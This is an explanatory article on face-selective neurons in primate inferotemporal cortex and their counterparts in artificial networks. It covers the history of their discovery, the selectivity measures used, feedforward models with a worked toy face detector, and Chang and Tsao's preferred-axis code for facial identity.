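# Face cells and the emergence of recognisable encodings in brains and neural networks

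## What is a face cell, and what is claimed about its origin?

A face cell is a neuron that responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. Neuroscientists have recorded most of them in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex of macaque monkeys, a late stage of the visual system in the lower part of the temporal lobe. Humans have face cells too, and some artificial neural networks that learn from images develop units with a similar bias.

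A single neuron receives pulses from other neurons and sends out its own, and nothing in its appearance suggests that it has to do with faces. Yet somewhere between the eye and IT cortex, a pattern of light becomes activity that an experimenter can describe with an everyday word such as "face". How this happens is a question about brains, but a similar question arises in machine learning, where researchers try to work out what the parts of trained networks represent.

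### Neurons, units and the stages of vision

Neurons signal in spikes, brief electrical pulses that all look much alike, so experimenters usually count them. The firing rate is the number of spikes per second. Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender reported in *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque* (1972) that almost all neurons in IT cortex fire at between 1 and 30 spikes per second even when nothing in particular is on the screen. A response is an increase or decrease from this background rate. About a fifth of the visually responsive neurons in the main part of IT cortex responded only with decreases. A neuron's firing rate also varies between showings of the same picture.

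A cell's tuning is how its response depends on the properties of the stimulus. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that had orientation tuning, meaning that they fired most to a line at one angle and less as the line tilted away from it.

Light strikes the retina, which sends signals through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. The signals then pass through further areas, including V2 and V4, to IT cortex. These stages form a processing hierarchy, in which early stages are near the eye and late ones are far from it. A cell's receptive field, the region of the visual field in which a stimulus can change its firing, tends to be larger at later stages. In the main part of IT cortex, Gross and colleagues measured a median receptive field of 409 square degrees, the area of a square about 20 degrees on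 a side. IT neurons begin to fire roughly 100 milliseconds after a picture appears, according to Kreiman's textbook chapter *From the Highest Echelons of Visual Processing to Cognition*.

An artificial neural network copies this layout in a much simplified form. Its units are numbers that a computer calculates, and they sit in layers. A unit takes the outputs x₁, x₂, … of units in the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

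output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

One common choice of f turns negative totals into zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the network's performance on its task. A unit's output is analogous to a cell's firing rate, so a unit has tuning in the same sense as a cell. Many image networks also use the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so they repeat one simple computation thousands of times.

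In a feedforward network, signals pass only from earlier layers to later ones. A network with loops sends some of its output back to the same stage or an earlier one, so a unit's activity depends partly on its own activity a moment before. A basic loop is a small, repeated circuit whose output influences its own input. The one-way route described above is a simplification, because the brain has many return connections. Kreiman notes, for example, that IT cortex receives input from V2, V3 and V4 and projects back to all three.

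### From a waved hand to face patches

At MIT in the 1960s, Charles Gross decided to record from single neurons in the IT cortex of monkeys, though he was not looking for faces. Lesion studies had shown that monkeys without this area learn visual tasks badly although their basic vision stays intact. As Gross recalls in his autobiographical chapter *Charles G. Gross*, he and his colleagues first showed diffuse light to anaesthetised monkeys and had to average 100 or more presentations to get a response from about a quarter of the cells. In awake monkeys, most cells fired to a wiggling finger, a burning cotton swab or a bottle brush, but he could not tell whether the firing depended on the object or only on the animal's interest in it.

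He went back to anaesthetised animals at Harvard, with Carlos Eduardo Rocha-Miranda and David Bender. One day, when no pattern of light would drive a cell, the team waved a hand at the screen and the cell fired vigorously. They spent the next 12 hours testing paper cutouts on it. Gross and colleagues wrote that the shapes that worked best were those that looked most, to the experimenters, like the shadow of a monkey's hand, and that no simple physical dimension explained the ranking. Shapes with fingers pointing down had very little effect.

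The evidence for faces in the same paper is much weaker. At least three cells responded more strongly to photographs of faces or trees than to the standard bars of light, but the team never determined which features mattered. Better evidence came a decade later. Yovel, Duchaine and Freiwald (2024), in *Cortical face processing systems*, reproduce a 1981 recording of a cell that fired to monkey and human faces, including reduced ones, but not to a scrambled face. Desimone, Albright and colleagues (1984), in *Stimulus-selective properties of inferior temporal neurons in the macaque*, tested IT neurons with edges, bars, and models of flowers, snakes, hands and faces. The responses of their face-selective neurons depended on how the facial features were arranged, and the neurons stayed selective when the stimulus changed size or position.

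Other neuroscientists were slow to accept this. The leap from lines and edges to faces seemed too large, and most visual physiologists had never heard of IT cortex as a visual area. Miller and Desimone (2019), in their obituary *Charles Gordon Gross (1936–2019)*, write that Hubel seemed sceptical when he visited the laboratory. Asked in confidence what IT cells were really selective for, he whispered, "really long bars," though he later became a strong believer.

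The doubts were reasonable, though, because nobody can show a cell every possible picture. A cell that fires most to faces out of a few dozen stimuli might fire more to something nobody tried. Doris Tsao, who later made many of the central discoveries about face cells, writes in Scientific American's *How the Brain Reads Faces* that sceptics at her talks asked why her cells could not be pomegranate cells or lawn mower cells.

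Face cells also seemed sparse, and in 1985 *Role of low and high spatial frequencies*, by Rolls, Baylis and Leonard, still described them as a small proportion of the visual neurons in the temporal lobe. But in 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues used functional MRI (fMRI), which measures local blood flow as a stand-in for neural activity, to find an area of the human brain that responded much more to faces than to other things. Tsao, then a graduate student at Harvard, scanned a monkey and found several such areas in IT cortex, where Gross had reported face cells scattered at random.

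Blood flow alone could not show whether a spot consisted mostly of face cells or held only slightly more of them than its surroundings. So Tsao and Winrich Freiwald lowered an electrode into one spot and recorded from its cells. Almost every cell responded strongly to faces and very little to other objects.

Later scans showed six of these face patches in each hemisphere of the macaque brain, in similar places across animals. Two that appear often in the research are ML, a middle patch, and AM, which is further forward and later in the hierarchy. A weak current applied to one patch activates the others but not the surrounding cortex. Responses begin later in the forward patches than in the rear ones, which suggests a hierarchy within the face system. Yovel and colleagues report that typically 90% or more of the visually responsive cells in a patch are face-selective, "depending on criterion".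 This is compatible with the older estimate, because cells that are rare across the temporal lobe can still make up most of a small patch of it.

### How selective is selective?

The criterion matters a good deal. Selectivity is how much more a cell or unit responds to one class of input than to others, and the usual measure is d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = (mean response to faces − mean response to objects) / pooled standard deviation

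The pooled standard deviation combines the spread of a cell's responses to faces with the spread of its responses to objects. With equal numbers of faces and objects, it is the square root of the average of the two variances. For example, a cell that averages 30 spikes a second for faces and 10 for objects, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, has a d′ of (30 − 10) / 10 = 2, which is a large separation.

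The same cell may still respond to some objects. Suppose the experimenter showed it ten objects. Nine evoked just under 7 spikes a second, and the tenth, a round clock, evoked 40. The mean for objects is then 10 and the standard deviation 10, as above, so the cell has a d′ of 2 even though it fires more to the clock than to the average face. If the experimenter had left out the clock, the cell would have seemed far more selective for faces than it is. A cell that averaged 12 spikes a second to faces and 10 to objects, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, would also have a d′ of 2, because d′ does not measure the size of a response.

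Recent recordings from people show that the share of neurons counted as face-selective depends on the test. Laurent, Jacques and colleagues (2025), in *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease in single neuron responses*, studied two patients with epilepsy who had electrodes in the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, to locate the source of their seizures. The patients watched six pictures a second, and every fifth picture was a face. Faces therefore appeared 1.2 times a second, and a neuron whose firing had a reliable rhythm at that frequency must have been responding differently to faces. By this test, 51 of the 52 visually responsive neurons in the first patient (98.1%) and 110 of 127 in the second (86.6%) were face-selective. A stricter statistical threshold lowered the shares to 86.5% and 77.9%.

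These numbers resemble those from monkey face patches, but only the first patient's neurons behaved like the monkeys'. His electrodes were in the face area that Kanwisher had described, and 40 of the 45 neurons that passed the stricter threshold fired more to faces. The second patient's electrodes were closer to the midline, in a region where fMRI shows a weaker signal for faces than for objects. There, 95 of 99 selective neurons fired *less* to faces, and about a third of the neurons were suppressed below their baseline firing rate. The rhythm test counts these 95 neurons as face-selective because it detects a difference in either direction, but their d′ would be negative, and they are not face cells in the sense used here. If we count only neurons that fired more to faces, the shares at the stricter threshold are 40 of 52 (77%) and 4 of 127 (3%). With one patient per region, we can't infer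 much from either figure about how human brains vary.

### One cell for one thing, or a pattern across many

Neuroscientists often took face cells as evidence for "grandmother cells", a term that began as a joke. Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT about a fictional surgeon who removes every cell that responds to "mother" from a patient's brain. The patient still understands what a mother is but has lost all notion of his own. The surgeon then turns to the cells for "grandmother". *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) sets out the serious version of the idea, in which a grandmother cell responds only to one specific, complex and meaningful thing. The brain might hold many copies of each such cell, so losing one would not erase the concept.

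A population code is the opposite extreme. Each cell responds to many things in varying degrees, and only the joint activity of the group identifies any one of them. One advantage is that the same number of cells can distinguish more people. Ten cells that are each either on or off can represent ten people if each person has a dedicated cell, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 if each person has a distinct pattern across all ten. However, an observer can no longer tell from one cell who is in view.

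Face cells don't fit neatly at either extreme. Gross points out that even the most selective ones usually respond to a variety of faces, though more weakly to some than to others. A single cell can therefore give good evidence that a face is present, but identifying whose face it is takes a group of cells. Gross also explained why face cells are so much more common than cells for objects such as bananas. Monkeys have more need to tell faces apart, and faces are harder to tell apart because they share the same layout. Some neurons elsewhere in the human brain, called concept cells, are closer to the grandmother-cell extreme.

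### The claim about origins

The thought that the brain builds up to such cells is older than their discovery. In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski predicted neurons for faces, hands and emotional expressions, and placed the ones for faces in the lower temporal cortex. Hubel and Wiesel had found that cells grow more selective from one visual stage to the next, and had left open how far the process went. Konorski extended it all the way to whole objects. Once face cells turned up, more or less where he had put them, it was tempting to generalise. Stated for brains and artificial networks alike, the resulting claim has three parts:

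1. Many simple repeated circuits, feedback loops among them, build up recognisable encodings.
2. Such encodings appear only late in the processing hierarchy.
3. Whoever finds them can read what the network represents.

Evidence for one part of the claim need not support the others. Yovel and colleagues call a hierarchy of processing stages the natural answer to how selectivity for complex shapes is assembled from simpler responses, and few in the field would disagree. But finding a chain of areas does not establish that simple steps are enough to produce a face cell, which must be shown separately. The loops also need their own argument, because the anatomical return connections prove that signals can travel backwards but not what those signals contribute.

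The word "only" in the second part is questionable. Experimenters have looked for face cells mostly in and around IT cortex, so a shortage of reports from earlier stages could partly reflect where they recorded. "Late" here means late in the hierarchy, not late after the picture appears or late in learning. The first two senses are easy to confuse because signals also travel back from later areas to earlier ones. Some time after its first response, a cell in an early area could be carrying information that has already passed through IT cortex.

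Reading is the most ambitious part of the claim, and the clock example already counts against its simplest version. The name "face cell" is based on a contrast between two sets of pictures, both chosen by the experimenter. Kreiman describes experiments in which an algorithm altered synthetic images step by step, keeping the changes that raised a neuron's firing rate. Some of the resulting images made IT neurons fire more than the natural photographs used before, and they contained mixtures of texture and broad strokes that have no ordinary name. If many neurons are like this, the ones that get a name may be an unusual sample, named because their tuning happens to match a human category.

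## How can simple repeated steps build a response to faces?

In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel proposed how the brain might build a V1 cell with orientation tuning. In their model, a row of cells in the thalamus with small receptive fields connects to a single V1 cell. As Priebe and Ferster (2008) explain, a line that lies along the row activates all of these thalamic cells, while a line at right angles to it activates only a few. If the V1 cell needs a lot of input to fire, it will fire to the first line but not the second. The V1 cell's preference for an angle comes from the wiring and the threshold, so the thalamic cells don't need to prefer one themselves.

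According to the feedforward account of face cells, the brain repeats simple steps at each stage of processing until some cells fire mostly in response to faces.

### The operations

The V1 cell in this model computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold θ:

s = [w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ − θ]₊

This is the formula for an artificial unit, with b = −θ and firing rates as the inputs. The plus sign means that a negative total becomes zero. Suppose five thalamic cells lie in a row, each with a weight of 1 and an output of 0 or 1, and θ is 4. A line along the row activates all five cells, so the V1 cell's output is 5 − 4 = 1. A line across the row activates only one or two cells, which makes the total negative and the output zero. With this threshold the V1 cell works like a logical AND, because it fires only if all its inputs are active.

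Hubel and Wiesel called cells of this type simple cells. They also found complex cells, which fire to a line at their preferred angle anywhere within a small region. They suggested that a complex cell collects the outputs of several simple cells that share a preferred angle but have slightly different positions. That works like a logical OR. Modellers call it pooling and often write it as a maximum:

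c = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₘ)

Pooling over detectors for the same pattern at different sizes gives tolerance to size in the same way. Adding the outputs would also give tolerance, but several poor matches could then produce the same total as one good match.

The last operation is normalisation, in which a cell's output is its own drive divided by the activity of its neighbours:

rᵢ = cᵢ / (σ + v₁c₁ + v₂c₂ + … + vₘcₘ)

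The v's are weights again, and σ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a cell's drive is 10, the weighted total for its neighbours is 40 and σ is 2. The output is 10/42, or about 0.24. If the contrast of the picture doubles, the output becomes 20/82, which is still about 0.24. The cell's output therefore depends mostly on how well the pattern matches its preference and very little on the contrast.

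DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, write that a weighted sum, a threshold and normalisation together almost fully account for how cells respond at the earliest visual stages. There is some evidence for normalisation among face cells too. In the face patch ML, nearly all of a cell's neighbours are also face cells, so an object beside a face should add little to either the cell's own input or the neighbouring activity that divides it. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* (2018) describes recordings from ML while a face and an object were on the screen together, at five relative contrasts. Normalisation by neighbours that also prefer faces could explain the responses.

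DiCarlo and his co-authors accept that neighbours that influence one another form a small loop within a stage, but they expect such local circuits to act in under 10 milliseconds and count them as part of the fast response. They use "largely feedforward" to mean a system that doesn't need signals to return from later areas to earlier ones.

### A toy face detector

A detector built from these operations needs only a handful of units. Give every point of a picture a brightness from 0 (black) to 10 (white), and compare five patches in a fixed layout: a forehead (F), a left and a right eye below it (L and R), a mouth (M) and a chin (C). Suppose a well-lit face has F = 8, L = 3, R = 4, M = 4 and C = 7. Three contrast units each subtract one patch from another:

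F − L = 5

F − R = 4

C − M = 3

Each contrast unit outputs 1 if its difference is greater than 2, and 0 otherwise. A fourth unit adds the three outputs and subtracts a threshold of 2.5. The face gives 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the fourth unit is active. If any of the contrasts is missing, the outputs add up to at most 2 and the fourth unit stays at zero. If there is a copy of this circuit at every position in the picture, and a final unit takes the maximum over all the copies, the final unit responds to the face wherever it is.

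But it fails in dim light. If everything is a third as bright, the differences shrink to about 1.7, 1.3 and 1, and none of the three contrast units responds. Normalisation fixes this by dividing each difference by the average brightness of the five patches, which is 5.2 in good light and about 1.7 in dim light. If we leave out σ to keep the sums simple, this gives 0.96, 0.77 and 0.58 in both cases, so a criterion of 0.4 instead of 2 works in either light.

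The same detector also fires at an American wall socket, which has two dark slots above a dark round hole in a white plate. With F = C = 9 and L = R = M = 1, each difference is 8 and the average is 4.2, so each contrast unit receives 1.9, far above the criterion. The output is 0.5, the same as for the face. Adding a fourth contrast, such as hair darker than the forehead, would exclude the socket but also bald people. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would make the detector respond to a face with a scarf over the mouth, but also to a house with two dark windows under a pale gable. The detector does not respond to a photographic negative of the face, because every difference changes sign.

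The order of the operations matters too, because a network has to combine features before it discards much information about where they are. If the network had pooled each contrast unit over the whole picture before adding the three together, a scrambled face would get the maximum score, because each contrast would be present somewhere. Rolls (2021), in *Learning Invariant Object and Spatial View Representations in the Brain*, makes the same point with lines. A vertical and a horizontal line can form a T, an L or a plus sign, and a network that has discarded their positions can't tell which of these they form.

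### Repeating the steps

One solution is to combine a few nearby features, pool the results over a small region, and repeat. In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a network this way, the neocognitron, with layers modelled on simple and complex cells. Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio's 1999 model, later known as HMAX, alternated the same two steps and pooled by taking the maximum of the inputs. Rolls's model, VisNet, has four layers of 32 × 32 units, and each unit has 200 or so inputs from a limited region of the layer below. Receptive fields become about 2.5 times as large from one layer to the next, so those in the fourth layer are about 16 times as large as those in the first. Competition within a layer typically leaves only the most active 1% or so of units on.

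DiCarlo and his co-authors go further and suggest that every small region of visual cortex follows the same procedure. Each region receives perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 inputs, passes them through operations like those above, and adjusts its weights so that its output makes objects slightly easier to tell apart than its input did. The resulting weights differ from region to region. The idea is attractive partly because genes would have to specify the procedure only once. Evolution could then add regions side by side to cover the visual field and in sequence to add stages.

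"Easier to tell apart" has an exact meaning here. Object identity is linearly readable from a group of cells if a weighted sum of their firing rates, compared with a threshold, is enough to say whether the object is present. A tiny example shows why the early stages fail this test. Take two neighbouring points, x₁ and x₂, each dark (0) or bright (1). The task is to report an edge, which means (1, 0) or (0, 1), and to stay silent for a uniform surface, (0, 0) or (1, 1). A weighted sum that does this would have to satisfy:

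w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ (both edges pass)

0 ≤ θ and w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ (both uniform surfaces fail)

The first line implies that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, which contradicts the second line, so no choice of weights works. But if we first compute u₁ = [x₁ − x₂]₊ and u₂ = [x₂ − x₁]₊, then u₁ + u₂ is 1 for both edges and 0 for both uniform surfaces, and a threshold of 0.5 separates them. The two new units add no information, but they put what was already in the points into a form that the next unit can use.

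DiCarlo and his co-authors call this untangling and cite good evidence that it happens. Simple weighted sums of spike counts from a few hundred IT neurons can identify objects accurately, even when the objects move, change size or appear against a new background, and IT neurons do this better than neurons at earlier stages. The change is gradual in at least one case. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* (2025) compares responses to natural-looking textures and to noise textures that lack their structure. The average d′ in favour of the natural-looking textures was small but rose at each step, from −0.07 in V1 to 0.15 in V2 and 0.50 in V4.

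There is weaker evidence that the brain uses the steps in these formulas. In 2012, stacks of these steps explained little of how individual cells well beyond V1 responded, and DiCarlo and his co-authors could not tell whether the formulas were wrong or there was too little data to fit so many weights. They also judged HMAX and its relatives insufficient, although these models could match people at recognising pictures shown very briefly and then covered by a mask. Trained networks have since done much better, but they raise their own questions about learning.

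### Do real face cells respond to parts?

If the brain assembles face cells from simpler parts, pieces of a face should drive them fairly predictably. The best place to test this is the rearmost face patch, PL, where the assembly should be least advanced. Issa and DiCarlo (2012), in *Precedence of the Eye Region in Neural Processing of Faces*, recorded there in two monkeys. They moved a small, soft-edged window at random over a photograph of a monkey's face, about 21 times a second, showing only a fragment at a time. They then calculated how much each half-degree square of the face contributed to the firing at each of 111 recording sites.

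In the first part of the response, 60 to 100 milliseconds after a fragment appeared, most sites gave the greatest weight to a single eye, the one on the opposite side of the visual field from the recorded hemisphere. Issa and DiCarlo also assembled 16 faces with every combination of left eye, right eye, nose and mouth inside a constant outline, and fitted each site's response as a plain sum:

response = w(outline) + w(left eye) + w(right eye) + w(nose) + w(mouth)

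with each part's weight left out when the part was absent. They concluded that the early response adds up features roughly linearly, and that the outline and the one eye do most of the work. An outline containing only that eye drove the cells nearly as well as the whole face, even with the eye in the wrong place. If only the eye was missing, the cells responded later. The nose, the mouth and the other eye contributed mainly to later activity.

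These cells pass the usual test for face cells, but something like "eye in an outline" would be a more accurate name for their first spikes. Issa and DiCarlo made all the altered pictures from the same monkey's face, so the exact weights might differ for other faces.

The toy detector's contrasts have a closer counterpart in real cells. Ohayon, Freiwald and Tsao (2012), in *What Makes a Cell Face Selective?*, divided a face-like picture into regions and changed the brightness of each region at random. Half of the face cells they recorded did not respond to some combinations and responded more strongly to others than to a real face. The responses depended mostly on which of two regions was brighter, such as the nose or the left eye. For a given pair of regions, different cells tended to prefer the same one to be brighter. *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection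 behavior* (2017) gives another example from the patch ML, a bright forehead above darker eyes. This pattern contains two of the toy detector's three contrasts.

Engineers had arrived at similar features independently. In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones published a fast face-detection algorithm that starts by comparing a few light and dark rectangles, then analyses only the places that pass. Ohayon and colleagues found that the contrasts preferred by face cells matched those used in computer vision. Under light from above, foreheads are usually brighter than eye sockets. Any system that learns to find faces could pick this up, so the match doesn't prove that monkeys and cameras use the same procedure.

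Other findings also fit with a dependence on brightness. People have great difficulty recognising familiar faces in photographic negatives, as Yue, Nasr and colleagues (2013) note in *FMRI analysis of contrast polarity processing in face-selective cortex*. In *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* (2021), Duyck, Chang and colleagues measured the responses of 71 face cells to pictures with colour differences but no brightness differences. The median response was about 1 spike per second above background, compared with 7.6 for coloured pictures that kept their light and dark areas. However, when Issa and DiCarlo reversed the contrast of the face, the eye region still had the greatest weight at the handful of PL sites they tested. Cells in PL may depend more on where the contrast is, with sensitivity to its direction first appearing in ML, but there are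 too few sites to say.

Parts also matter in ML, but there a simple sum of their effects explains only part of a cell's response. In *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009) used cartoon faces, which drove ML cells to 83% of their average response to real faces, compared with 17% for objects. They tested 33 cells with all 2⁷ = 128 versions of a cartoon face in which each of seven parts (hair, outline, eyes, irises, eyebrows, nose and mouth) was either present or missing. One to four parts directly influenced each cell. On average, these separate effects explained 52% of the variation in a cell's response, and interactions between pairs of parts explained another 18%.

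On average, the response to the whole cartoon was only 42% of the sum of the responses to its seven parts. A plain weighted sum would give 100%. Either normalisation or a ceiling on the firing rate would produce this shortfall, but the experiment doesn't show which was responsible. A cell could therefore fire at its maximum rate both to a whole face and to several incomplete ones, which is useful for an animal that often sees faces partly hidden by leaves.

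Freiwald and colleagues then varied the shapes of the parts. Their cartoon face had 19 adjustable dimensions, such as the distance between the eyes. Each dimension had 11 values, and all of them changed at random every 117 milliseconds. Of 272 cells, 90% were tuned to at least one dimension. These cells were tuned to 2.8 dimensions on average, and none to more than eight. Cells were most often tuned to the ratio of the face's height to its width (59% of cells), followed by the size of the irises (46%). Most tuning curves peaked at an extreme value, often one that no real primate has, and many rose almost in a straight line from one extreme to the other. A weighted sum behaves this way, and the preferred-axis account of what face cells encode starts from this result.

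But the same study contains evidence against a simple bag of parts. The tuning's strength depended on whether a whole, upright face was present, and a feature's effect depended on its position in that face. An early eye detector followed by some kind of context-dependent scaling could make a part's effect depend on the rest of the face, which a single layer of weights could not do.

### What changes along the face patches

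A face is harder to recognise after it turns to the side than after it moves to the left, because turning changes how the face looks. The nose hides one eye, and one person's profile can look more like another person's profile than like the first person's front view. Wallis (2013), in *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition*, reviews evidence that tolerance to position and size grows along the pathway, and that true tolerance to view comes last, when cells pool the outputs of others that already tolerate changes of position and size.

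Freiwald and Tsao's *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System* (2010) compared responses to the same people at several head angles. In the middle patches, including ML, cells responded to particular views. In AL, a patch further forward, many cells responded similarly to mirror-image views of a person, such as the left and right profiles. In AM, the cells' preferences for individuals were almost independent of the view.

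The maximum formula could produce this if a cell in AM pooled over cells for the left profile, the front view and the right profile of one person. But something has to select the right inputs. Copies of a detector at neighbouring positions are easy to pool because they all detect the same pattern, while a front view and a profile share few features. Rolls reports that VisNet can learn to treat visually different views of an object as the same object, while HMAX can't. The difference comes from how VisNet learns which images belong together, not from its basic operations.

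Selectivity for faces rises along the patches as well. Duyck and colleagues measured it with an index other than d′:

index = (response to faces − response to other things) / (|response to faces| + |response to other things|)

The "other things" were bodies and fruit, and responses were measured as changes from the background firing rate. The median index was 0.60 for 102 cells in ML and 0.92 for 71 cells in AL. For cells that increased their firing to both faces and other things, an index of 0.60 means that the response to faces was 4 times as large, and 0.92 means 24 times. The second ratio is less dramatic than it sounds, because the ratio grows without limit as the response to other things approaches zero, and any cell whose firing falls below background in response to other things automatically scores 1.

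Duyck and colleagues included only cells with an index of at least one third, but this probably isn't the reason for the rise. The cutoff removed 49 of 151 cells in ML (32%) and 12 of 83 in AL (14%), so putting them back would lower the figure for ML more. Differences between animals are a bigger worry, because 49 of the 71 AL cells came from a monkey with no recordings in ML. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* (2020) compares an earlier step within one monkey and, using a similar index, reports averages of 0.24 in PL and 0.63 in ML.

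*Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (2022) suggests that cells in the last patches can respond to less than a complete face. The experimenters swapped the eyes, mouths, heads and bodies of different monkeys in realistic pictures and recorded 208 face-selective neurons in AM and its neighbour AF. The neurons responded mostly to individual features and had little preference for particular combinations. So a late cell can tolerate large changes in the whole image and still depend on a small part of it. The patches also form parallel routes, according to *Bidirectional and parallel relationships in macaque face circuit* (2022). ML and AL, on the outer route, are more sensitive to head direction, while patches deeper in the fold of cortex are more sensitive to facial expression.

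### How late is a preference for faces?

The stages also differ slightly in timing. DiCarlo and his co-authors put the average delay from one cortical area to the next at about 10 milliseconds. At PL, the preference for faces peaks within the first 40 milliseconds of the response, which leaves little time for signals to travel to later areas and back.

Delays this short are easy to misjudge. In the data from Duyck and colleagues, ML responded before AL in both monkeys with recordings from the two patches: after 125 milliseconds against 135 in one, and 75 against 95 in the other. But when cells from all the monkeys are pooled, the later patch, AL, seems to respond first, with a median delay of 85 milliseconds against 95 in ML. This is because most of the AL cells came from the third monkey, whose responses were quick.

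A more serious challenge to "late" comes from outside the cortex. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps turn the eyes and head towards things, receives signals directly from the retina and also from the visual cortex. Yu, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *Short-latency preference for faces in primate superior colliculus depends on visual cortex*, found that neurons there respond more to faces than to other objects within about 40 milliseconds of a picture appearing, well before the face patches do. The researchers could distinguish faces from other objects with about 80% accuracy using the neurons' combined activity.

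To test whether this fast response relies on a direct route from the retina, Yu and colleagues temporarily silenced the part of the thalamus that relays retinal signals to the cortex. This nearly abolished visual responses in the superior colliculus, including the preference for faces, so the signals must pass through the cortex first. At 40 milliseconds, they can only have reached its early areas. Because almost the whole visual response disappeared, the experiment doesn't show where the preference arises. Early visual cortex might supply an input that already favours faces, or the superior colliculus might create the preference by combining ordinary contrast signals.

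Either way, a preference for faces can appear before IT cortex has responded. The toy detector makes this less surprising, because it separates most faces from most objects with just two layers of weighted sums and one round of pooling. Such a crude detector would be enough to make a monkey look towards something that might be a face. Telling one face from another at any angle is a different task, and the evidence for that ability still comes from the far end of the pathway.

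## What does a face cell encode?

To tell one face from another, the brain needs cells that respond differently to different faces. A cell could store an example, firing most to one particular face and less to faces that look less like it. Or it could measure a single quantity that every face has to some degree, while other cells measure other quantities. Many of the tuning curves that Freiwald and colleagues obtained with cartoon faces rose steadily from one extreme to the other, which fits measurement better than storage. But the cartoons had only 19 adjustable dimensions, which made them a poor substitute for real faces.

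Le Chang and Doris Tsao tested both ideas with realistic faces in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017).

### A direction in face space

Chang and Tsao started with front-view photographs of 200 people and marked 58 landmarks on each face by hand. The positions of the landmarks describe the shape of a face. They then warped every photograph until its landmarks sat at the average positions. They used the word "appearance" for the differences that remained, such as skin tone and texture.

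Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of data varies most. Chang and Tsao used it to condense shape and appearance into 25 numbers each. A face is then a point in a 50-dimensional space with the average face at the centre. Most dimensions affect several parts of the face at once. The first shape dimension, for example, changes the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes.

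The procedure also works in reverse, so a computer can draw a face from any 50 numbers. Chang and Tsao generated 2,000 faces this way and showed each one to two monkeys for 150 milliseconds, three to five times per cell. They recorded from 106 face cells in the middle patches (ML and its neighbour MF) and 99 in AM. They found that a cell's firing rate was roughly a weighted sum of the 50 numbers:

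r = c·f + b = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₅₀f₅₀ + b

Here r is the firing rate, f is the list of numbers for the face, c is the cell's list of weights, and b is the cell's response to the average face, for which all 50 numbers are zero. The weights define a direction in the space, called the cell's preferred axis. The firing rate depends only on how far along this axis the face lies, called its projection onto the axis.

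A version with three dimensions shows how two different-looking faces can produce the same response in a cell. Let f₁ be the width of the face, f₂ the thickness of the eyebrows and f₃ the height of the hairline, all measured from the average. Suppose c = (4, 3, 0) and b = 20. Anna has a wide face, slightly thin eyebrows and an average hairline, so her numbers are (2, −1, 0). Ben has a narrow face, thick eyebrows and a high hairline, so his are (−1, 3, 2).

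Anna: 4 × 2 + 3 × (−1) + 0 × 0 + 20 = 25

Ben: 4 × (−1) + 3 × 3 + 0 × 2 + 20 = 25

The difference between the two faces is (3, −4, −2), which is at right angles to the preferred axis because 4 × 3 + 3 × (−4) + 0 × (−2) = 0. Adding any multiple of this difference to a face leaves the firing rate unchanged. In 50 dimensions there are 49 independent directions like this, so a single cell is insensitive to most of the ways faces can differ.

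A cell that instead stored an example face, such as (1.6, 1.2, 0) on the same axis, would fire more to Anna than to Ben, because Anna is 2.2 units from that face and Ben is 3.7.

Chang and Tsao engineered faces that looked drastically different but should have the same effect on a given cell, and single cells did respond identically to them. Firing rose in a ramp along the preferred axis and stayed flat in directions at right angles to it. This was true even of some AM cells that fire to only a few individuals, whatever the angle of the head, and that had seemed to store particular people. An axis can explain this selectivity, because if a cell needs a large total to fire, only the few faces far out along its axis will reach that total. A stored face very far from all the tested ones would give almost the same results, since surfaces of equal distance from a remote point are nearly flat,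 but that face would not look like anybody.

Chang and Tsao found each cell's axis by averaging the faces they had shown, weighting each by the number of spikes it evoked. On average, cells were significantly tuned to 6.1 of the 50 dimensions. Most cells in the middle patches depended more on shape, while cells in AM depended more on appearance. This fits the tolerance of AM cells to different views, because a small turn of the head moves the landmarks but leaves the skin much the same.

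### Reconstructing a face from about 200 cells

One cell cannot distinguish Anna from Ben, but two can. Suppose a second cell follows the rule r = f₁ − 2f₂ + 15. It fires 19 spikes a second to Anna and 8 to Ben. An experimenter who measured 25 spikes a second in the first cell and 19 in the second could work backwards:

4f₁ + 3f₂ = 25 − 20 = 5

f₁ − 2f₂ = 19 − 15 = 4

The only solution is f₁ = 2 (Anna's width) and f₂ = −1 (her eyebrows). Her hairline remains unknown because it has zero weight in both cells.

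Chang and Tsao did the same with 205 cells and 50 unknowns. Real firing rates are noisy, so they used linear regression to find the best conversion from rates to features. They fitted the conversion to 1,999 faces, predicted the 50 features of the remaining face, and repeated this for every face. Then they drew the predicted faces.

The drawings look very much like the faces that the monkeys saw, but some of the likeness comes from the drawing program, which turns most combinations of 50 numbers into a plausible face and would have done so even with random firing. A better test is whether the prediction is closer to the right face than to other faces. Among 40 faces, it was closest to the right one about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. People also matched the drawings to the original faces more often than to very similar alternatives.

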